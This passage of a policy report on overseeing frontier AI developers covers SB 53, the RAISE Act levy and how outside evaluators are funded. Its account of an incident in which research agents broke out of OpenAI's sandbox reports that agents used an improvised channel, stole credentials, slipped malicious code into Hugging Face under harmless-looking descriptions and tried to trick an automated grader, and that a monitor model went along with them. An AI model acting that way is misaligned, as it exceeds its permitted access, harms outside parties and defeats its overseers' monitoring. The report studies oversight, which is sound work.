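Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Companies submit these and their incident reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the state must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

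Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is about a seventh of the likely cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate a single incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that she did not know whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

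### How OpenAI missed its agents' break-in

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the July 2026 break-in that show who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating through an improvised channel and accessing the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
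| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They shut it down and rebuilt it with new protections; security tests resumed on July 7 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion that had begun on July 11 | It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the intrusion | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
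| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the break-in began, and another team had seen signs of trouble a month before that. Better detection software alone might not have helped, because employees saw all three early signals but did not recognize how serious they were. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders did not know about the improvised channel in early July, and that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

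The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it to Hugging Face until the next day, a week after the break-in had ended. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini he was "not really sure" why any frontier developer would not monitor its agents' logs constantly.

#### What OpenAI disclosed

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting the intrusion and said its own security team had also found the activity. The statement did not mention the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI described in its technical report on August 26. That report prompted Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

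In the technical report, OpenAI is candid about several mistakes, but it chose what to include. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The report also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's review included code and other evidence from its systems.

#### What OpenAI changed

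OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behavior, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The company has also tightened its controls on internet access. It is writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate and who can order a shutdown. In August it was still developing tools to stop tests across the whole company.

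OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment in hindsight, and no outsider has confirmed it. A day's notice would have helped only if the staff had acted on it. The rule on pausing may matter more than the new monitors, because it addresses the mistake OpenAI made on June 27.

#### What the case says about released products

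The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, was also involved, but OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore not evidence that the filters on OpenAI's products fail.

OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software that surround its products. With those in place, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. The company also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested. These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they concern a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about.

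Alerts are probably hard to judge in products too. Popular products generate far more activity than an internal test, so staff have more false alarms to sort through. But customers can report faults in a product, while nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed this test until it affected other companies.

### Why companies spend too little and publish too little

A company has good reasons to prevent incidents, since they can drive away customers, lead to lawsuits and weaken investors' trust. OpenAI had a strong incentive to investigate the break-in thoroughly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But a company bears only part of the harm that an incident causes.

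Suppose pausing a test of AI agents costs a developer $200,000 in lost research time. If the agents break out, the developer loses $20 million and other people lose $80 million. Pausing saves the developer money only if the chance of a breakout is above 1%, but it saves money overall at any chance above 0.2%. If staff put the chance at 0.5%, the developer's expected loss from a breakout is $100,000, so continuing is cheaper for the developer even though the total expected loss is $500,000.

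The same gap affects how much a developer spends on monitors and investigators. OpenAI's new rule on pausing should narrow that gap, because an employee who halts a test no longer has to prove that something is wrong. But the company wrote the rule and can change it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances.

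Developers also have considerable freedom to keep incidents quiet. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not catastrophic. A developer's agents could therefore break into another company without the law requiring the developer to tell the state or the public.

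Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models broke into outside systems. Anthropic found its three cases after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to look, so voluntary disclosure can spread. But Mission Local reports that in early September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. KQED cautions that a developer's silence does not mean it has had no incidents.

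California may narrow this freedom. In November 2026 state officials recommended broader incident reporting and mandatory independent checks throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and SB 53's definition of an incident still applies.

### What outsiders cannot replace

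SB 53 relies on developers to manage their own risks because they have much of the necessary expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before regulators commit to detailed rules. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, but the argument about expertise is sound. OpenAI's engineers know how its systems fit together and which behavior is normal, and an outsider would need months to learn this.

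The speed at which AI agents can act is an even better reason to keep developers involved. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters in less than 13 hours. A quarterly auditor or a regulator waiting 15 days for a report could not have stopped them. Only the developer, or someone with direct control over its systems, can block a dangerous request as it arrives, halt a test or retrain a model.

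Few outsiders could afford to search 7 billion logs, and customers might reasonably object to a third party reading their conversations. Developers will therefore have to do most of the routine monitoring, whoever pays for the rest.

Checking the monitors is much cheaper. An outsider could stage a harmless breakout to see whether it triggers an alert, or compare a sample of past alerts with what staff did about them. In this case, the second check would have revealed the June 27 decision to let the test continue. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behavior, but had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked.

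## Who pays for outside evaluation of frontier AI models?

AI companies run most of the tests they cite when they release a frontier model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The study traced each of the 519 evaluations in those cards to the organization behind it, and then to that organization's funders. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves, and other organizations carried out about 166, or roughly two per card.

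The same few outside evaluators appear in several companies' model cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes mainly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. If one large funder stopped funding them, outside checks on several developers could shrink at once.

The study could count only evaluations that developers chose to mention and funding that someone had disclosed. A simple percentage also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a months-long investigation. Because system cards mostly describe tests done before release, they contain little information about who pays for checks afterward.

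### How evaluators cover their costs

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, relies mainly on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also given it money, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies.

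METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which is stricter than its earlier policy. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, METR's head, Beth Barnes, wrote that the group was open to such donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies were offering such high pay.

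Donations can be irregular. Redwood Research, the other nonprofit involved in the investigation, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in a single year, so the drop may look worse than it was. But Redwood's assets did fall from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

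Other evaluators accept payment from the companies they test. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both. Some declined. OpenAI said that no payment depended on the results.

The contract excerpts OpenAI published with that statement gave the company considerable control in other ways. Assessors needed written approval before publishing research based on the work, and the contract's terms were confidential, so an assessor might have been unable to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that OpenAI had the final say on what its system cards included from an assessor's report.

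The research group Epoch AI does paid work for outside partners. On its *Support us* page, it promises to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would and to disclose any industry sponsorship. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success regardless of who pays for a given project.

Taxpayers fund a third group of evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither needs a developer's money. But when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily, so an institute with the budget for a test could still lack access to the model. The EU has gone further by giving its regulator legal powers over frontier models. It also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 (Stan,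 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

Nearly all these groups also depend on developers for free use of their models. METR uses "significant free tokens" (chunks of text by which developers measure and charge for use) for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. In the post, Barnes wrote that several companies provided this access even when METR was not testing a particular model for them, and listed it among METR's conflicting incentives.

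### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR did the work and published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on August 26. They say they took no payment from OpenAI, in line with METR's usual policy. They did accept free credits, and used about $400,000 worth.

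They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had shared an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of them were trying to work out how an automated scorer would grade their tests so they could trick it.

#### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI decided how long the investigators could stay. The original plan was two days at its offices, and OpenAI invited them back twice for two days each.

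The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement excluded questions about OpenAI's safeguards and response, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents, and how the behavior had arisen in training.

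The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine the narrower period of July 7 to 13. OpenAI's June 27 decision to let a security test continue fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators could not assess it because OpenAI's response was off limits.

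OpenAI also supplied the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their second draft that this set was incomplete, and in response OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To check the larger set, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

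This check shows what independent investigators can add. Without it, readers would have had only OpenAI's word that the data was nearly complete. But the check worked because OpenAI was willing to hand over more. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI used its right to redact the report to limit verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the excerpts they had to cut. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said in their summary statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

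#### What the credits paid for

The credits alone were worth more than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the low end of their estimate for an entire limited audit. If the three investigators had worked every weekday from July 29 to August 26 at $2,000 a day each, their time would have cost $126,000, and computing would have made up about three-quarters of the total. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than they were worth. At its reported 70% margin on computing, $400,000 of credits would cost it about $120,000.

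The investigators needed so much computing because they used AI agents to analyze the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million to speed up the analysis.

The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) puts Sol's share of the activity at about 5%. When reviewing an agent, Sol often accepted that agent's point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

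With $400,000 of its own, METR could have paid to use a rival company's model for a second opinion. But it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to let confidential transcripts leave OpenAI's control or to run the rival's model inside OpenAI's offices.

### Does payment in kind create dependence?

OpenAI gives METR free credits, which bring it less influence than a fee would. METR can use the credits only to run models, and it pays its staff from donations, so their salaries do not depend on OpenAI.

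Credits can still change how an evaluator works. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR (2026) lists several reasons it did not notice the heavy use, including that it was not paying for the tokens, so nothing naturally limited spending. An evaluator that doesn't pay for its tokens may also have trouble judging how much of its research would stop without the credits.

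Donors could replace the credits, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts, the conversations with nine of its researchers and the invitations to return. In the earlier calculation for auditors in Gujarat, the value of keeping a client was its future fees. For METR, the value is mostly future access, which only a few frontier developers can provide.

Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

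The footnote is unusually direct evidence of pressure on an evaluator that takes no fee. It does not show that METR changed a finding, and few paid auditors would voluntarily disclose such pressure. Both worries would have remained if a foundation had paid for every token, because the developer could still refuse the next investigation. A legal right of access would address them more directly than a different source of funding.

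A few cheaper measures would help with the credits. A developer could commit to a fixed amount for several years, so that an unwelcome report would not put the next year's credits at risk. Evaluators could publish the value of the credits they receive, as METR did in this case. Donors could pay for enough computing to repeat the most important analyses on another company's model, where confidentiality allows.

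### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access similar to an employee's. The arrangement resembles the OCC's practice of stationing examiners at large banks, except that a developer can choose whether to have an evaluator.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

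In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. The companies have since made very different arrangements.

#### Accenture and METR

Anthropic has announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this evaluation work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

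Each company has committed an average of $200 million a year, many times what Brundage and colleagues estimate continuous verification of one developer would cost. That much money could help with the shortage of trained evaluators.

Even $200 million a year would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. Arthur Andersen could also have afforded to lose Enron. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations, and its managers may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture does. Accenture also benefits when customers trust AI, because it earns money helping them adopt it.

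Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's donors pay the employees' wages because METR has a policy against taking money from AI companies.

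Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, except that it receives free computing. An embedded evaluator cannot fully meet the operational part, because it works in the developer's building, on the developer's equipment and with the developer's permission.

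#### What companies can remove

Under the new terms, Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Companies have had varying degrees of power over METR's 2026 publications.

| METR's work | Company's power before publication | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
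| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Limited direct excerpts of agents' reasoning, among other redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

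METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use. They say Anthropic's feedback changed none of their conclusions. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they saw fewer secrets than an embedded evaluator would.

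The November assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, drew on much deeper access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say when redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

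Anthropic redacted far more after giving up its veto than it had while holding one, probably because METR had seen more confidential material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, but redactions do limit what readers can check. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. That makes it more important who pays METR and what METR could lose by displeasing Anthropic.

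METR published one conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. Anthropic sets thresholds in advance that should warn it when AI begins to speed up research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This is evidence that METR can disagree in public under the new arrangement, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

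#### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the promise to host evaluators a unilateral commitment, and Charnock and colleagues understand it as ongoing. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. The company could decline to renew the arrangement, though it would have to explain this to a public told to expect METR's reports.

METR can leave too, and its donors would still pay its staff, whereas an evaluator that relied on Anthropic's fees would have to find another client or dismiss people. Because METR refuses payment, it can threaten to withdraw over unacceptable redactions without risking its payroll.

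### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the assessments pilots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

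Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the clearest account of its terms. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misbehavior in its models. The main terms are these:

- Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices, infrastructure and workspace.
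- OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access as it goes. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can publish what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
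- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models could hide the kind of problem that led to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. The committee would learn of such a problem from the unredacted report, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act on it.

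Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly as essential to the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable.

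Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake or offhand remark, but it also lets the company limit what Apollo can publish from these conversations, which are one of the main benefits of working in its offices.

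METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. It would look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and would choose its priorities within the access OpenAI grants.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a developer that might buy its evaluator has influence that rules about fees do not cover.

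OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that OpenAI has not yet closed. A delay past the release of a new model would do much more harm, because customers and regulators would make decisions without the findings.

The pilots are short enough that OpenAI can let one expire instead of cancelling it. Transluce says the two sides intend to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. The two sides could have avoided this problem at little expense by agreeing on the next assessment before the first began.

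### Laws that create a market for auditors

Some laws now require developers to seek outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, according to Charnock and colleagues. Each year, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor to check whether they have complied with the relevant section of the law. The same section requires them to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks.

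The audit checks whether a developer met the law's requirements, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. A developer could comply fully with a weak framework. A yearly audit could also miss several model releases, so it would not provide continuous oversight on its own, though it would add to it.

The law requires a developer to "retain", or hire, an auditor, so it starts from the auditee-pays arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. A developer can no longer avoid an audit, but it can still choose which auditor to hire. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year, the minimum Brundage and colleagues give for a deeper audit, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five more years. An honest report that loses the client would cost the auditor $5 million in future fees.

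If the chance that someone exposes a false report is 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to make lying unprofitable. At 20%, the rate of back-checks in Gujarat, it would have to exceed $25 million. Large audit firms have reputations worth more than that, but a small specialist might not. Illinois could reduce the necessary penalty further by limiting how many consecutive years an auditor may serve the same developer, or by having someone other than the developer assign the auditor.

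#### California

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about the people who evaluate AI systems. Stan reports that SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies qualified to assess AI systems, by January 1, 2028. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill.

Certification could keep out incompetent evaluators and give honest ones a credential that customers recognize. If the state could also withdraw it, a verifier would have more to lose from a false report. But certifying a verifier does not by itself change who hires and pays it. TÜV Rheinland held an official designation throughout the years it failed to detect PIP's fraud. If developers can choose and pay their certified verifiers, California will face a similar risk.

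The state will also have to decide how much money a verifier can take from AI companies and still count as independent. A strict limit would suit METR and Transluce but might exclude Accenture, which has far more staff. With a loose limit, the state would fill its list of verifiers sooner but could certify firms that sell consulting to the developers they assess. Evidence from credit ratings suggests California should examine consulting and other such services at least as closely as the audit fee.

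The second law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. Its 2025 version would have required them to enroll with the same agency and would have let the public report their misconduct. A public register would make it easier to see which auditors are active, and misconduct reports could supplement formal inspections. Neither would replace repeating some of an auditor's tests, because customers and employees can report only the failures they notice.

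#### The federal draft

The Great American AI Act is still a draft federal proposal, so it does not yet require any developer to hire an auditor or disclose who funds one. For now, US requirements of this kind come from the states, though New York has chosen instead to charge developers for public oversight.

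## Can a levy on AI developers pay for a public overseer?

From January 1, 2027, New York will make the largest AI developers pay for a state office that oversees them. A developer that dislikes the office's conclusions cannot stop paying and still operate lawfully in the state. Anthropic, by contrast, could decline to renew its arrangement with METR. But the New York law gives the office no right to examine a model, and the office will mostly review what developers send it.

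### How New York's levy works

The levy is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended final version in March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the levy works like this:

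1. A company checks whether it is a "large frontier developer". The thresholds match those in California's SB 53: a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and revenue above $500 million, including affiliates', in the previous calendar year.
2. The company files a statement with the state that identifies its main owners and contacts. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change.
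3. The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers in New York, charges each large frontier developer a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the act.
4. The company pays. Without a current statement and payment, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, although Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the act nor the state's announcement names any company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build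 products on them, are not frontier developers. A hospital that builds a tool on OpenAI's model would therefore not owe the levy.

The fines for ignoring the levy are small. A developer that fails to file its statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. One that fails to pay owes a penalty of "an amount equal to the assessments owed", but the act is unclear on whether this is added to the original assessment. If it isn't, a developer loses little by refusing to pay until the state forces it to. The ban on operating is a much bigger threat, but officials would probably hesitate to impose it over an unpaid assessment if millions of New Yorkers used the service.

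### The office and its budget

The overseer is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Asrow (2026) testified as acting head of DFS in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that DIGIT would be a stand-alone office with the department's support. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul introduced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21.

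The act does not set the office's budget or staff size. DFS's other teams give a rough idea of what the office might cost. In the 2025–26 budget proposal, the department had 1,441 employees and $471 million for operations, according to PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by a public employees' union. That is about $327,000 per employee. Harris (2025), the head of the department, testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that it had more than 60 people regulating cryptocurrency and had hired more than 25 to oversee companies that manage prescription drug benefits. At the average cost per employee, teams of those sizes would cost about $20 million and $8 million a year.

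DFS gets all its money from the companies it regulates. Yet Harris also told legislators that the department was "underfunded, understaffed" when she joined in 2021. A levy determines who pays, but the legislature still approves the department's spending each year. Some of what DFS collects also goes to other state programs, including firefighter training and health screening for newborns. The RAISE Act limits its levy to the cost of administering the act, which should make the money harder to divert.

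#### How DFS might send the bill

The act does not define "pro rata", so DFS will have to choose a formula. Its practice with cryptocurrency companies suggests how the billing might work. Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies* describes four quarterly bills based on the regulatory team's estimated budget, then a final bill based on actual spending. The quarterly bills give the team money in advance to hire people, and the final bill adjusts the total so that companies pay only for what the team spends.

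DFS can charge cryptocurrency companies only for expenses "solely attributable" to regulating them, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The RAISE Act, by contrast, also covers indirect costs. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes plans for DIGIT to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general, and AI developers may object if the indirect costs they are charged seem to include its other work.

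#### What the levy leaves out

DIGIT will receive confidential incident reports and quarterly risk summaries much like those that developers send to California, but the deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Its public annual reports, due from 2028, will contain only anonymized information about incidents.

The state attorney general enforces most of the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it. The act lets DFS recover the costs of administering it but does not mention the attorney general's costs. If the levy doesn't cover those costs, the state could have too few people to take developers to court, even with plenty to read their reports.

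Testing is also separate. Hochul has launched a research center at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 scientists to test frontier models independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Chip Dispatch puts the center's funding at $55 million. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to let the center or DIGIT inspect a model's internal workings, and as Goyal and colleagues showed, ample funding cannot always make up for an auditor's lack of access.

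### Splitting the bill

The choice of formula affects who pays far more than it affects the office. Suppose DIGIT spends $12 million a year on the act, enough for about 37 people at DFS's average cost per person. The four companies and their revenues in this table are invented.

| Company | Total revenue | AI revenue | Equal shares | Shares by total revenue | Shares by AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
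| A, a large technology group | $400 billion | $40 billion | $3 million | $8 million | $4.8 million |
| B, a smaller technology group | $150 billion | $10 billion | $3 million | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| C, an AI specialist | $40 billion | $40 billion | $3 million | $0.8 million | $4.8 million |
| D, a smaller AI specialist | $10 billion | $10 billion | $3 million | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |

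Equal shares are easy to calculate, and they make some sense because every large developer has to file the same documents. But they take a larger percentage of revenue from smaller companies. If a fifth developer with revenue just above $500 million joined these four, it would owe $2.4 million, or nearly 0.5% of its revenue. The same bill would be 0.0006% of Company A's revenue. A company approaching the threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

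Total revenue is also easy to use, because the act already relies on it to decide who is a large frontier developer. However, Company A would pay two-thirds of the bill mainly because of businesses such as advertising and retail. A levy based on AI revenue would match the activity that DIGIT oversees, but Company A could dispute how much of its income comes from AI. For example, a search engine that answers questions with a language model earns money from advertisements, and no obvious share of that money counts as AI revenue.

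### What happened when the EU charged online platforms

The European Union has charged large online platforms for their own supervision since 2023. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules on matters such as illegal content and advertising, and the European Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates what this will cost and divides the bill in proportion to users:

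fee before the cap = total cost × the service's share of all users

There is also a cap:

maximum fee = 0.05% × the provider's worldwide net profit in the previous year

If the cap reduces one provider's fee, the Commission spreads the difference among providers that have not reached their own caps. In 2023 it set out to collect about €45 million. Meta made a profit of $23.2 billion in 2022, which put its cap at $11.6 million, or about €11 million, and the Commission reportedly charged it that amount. Google reportedly owed about €22 million, nearly half the total.

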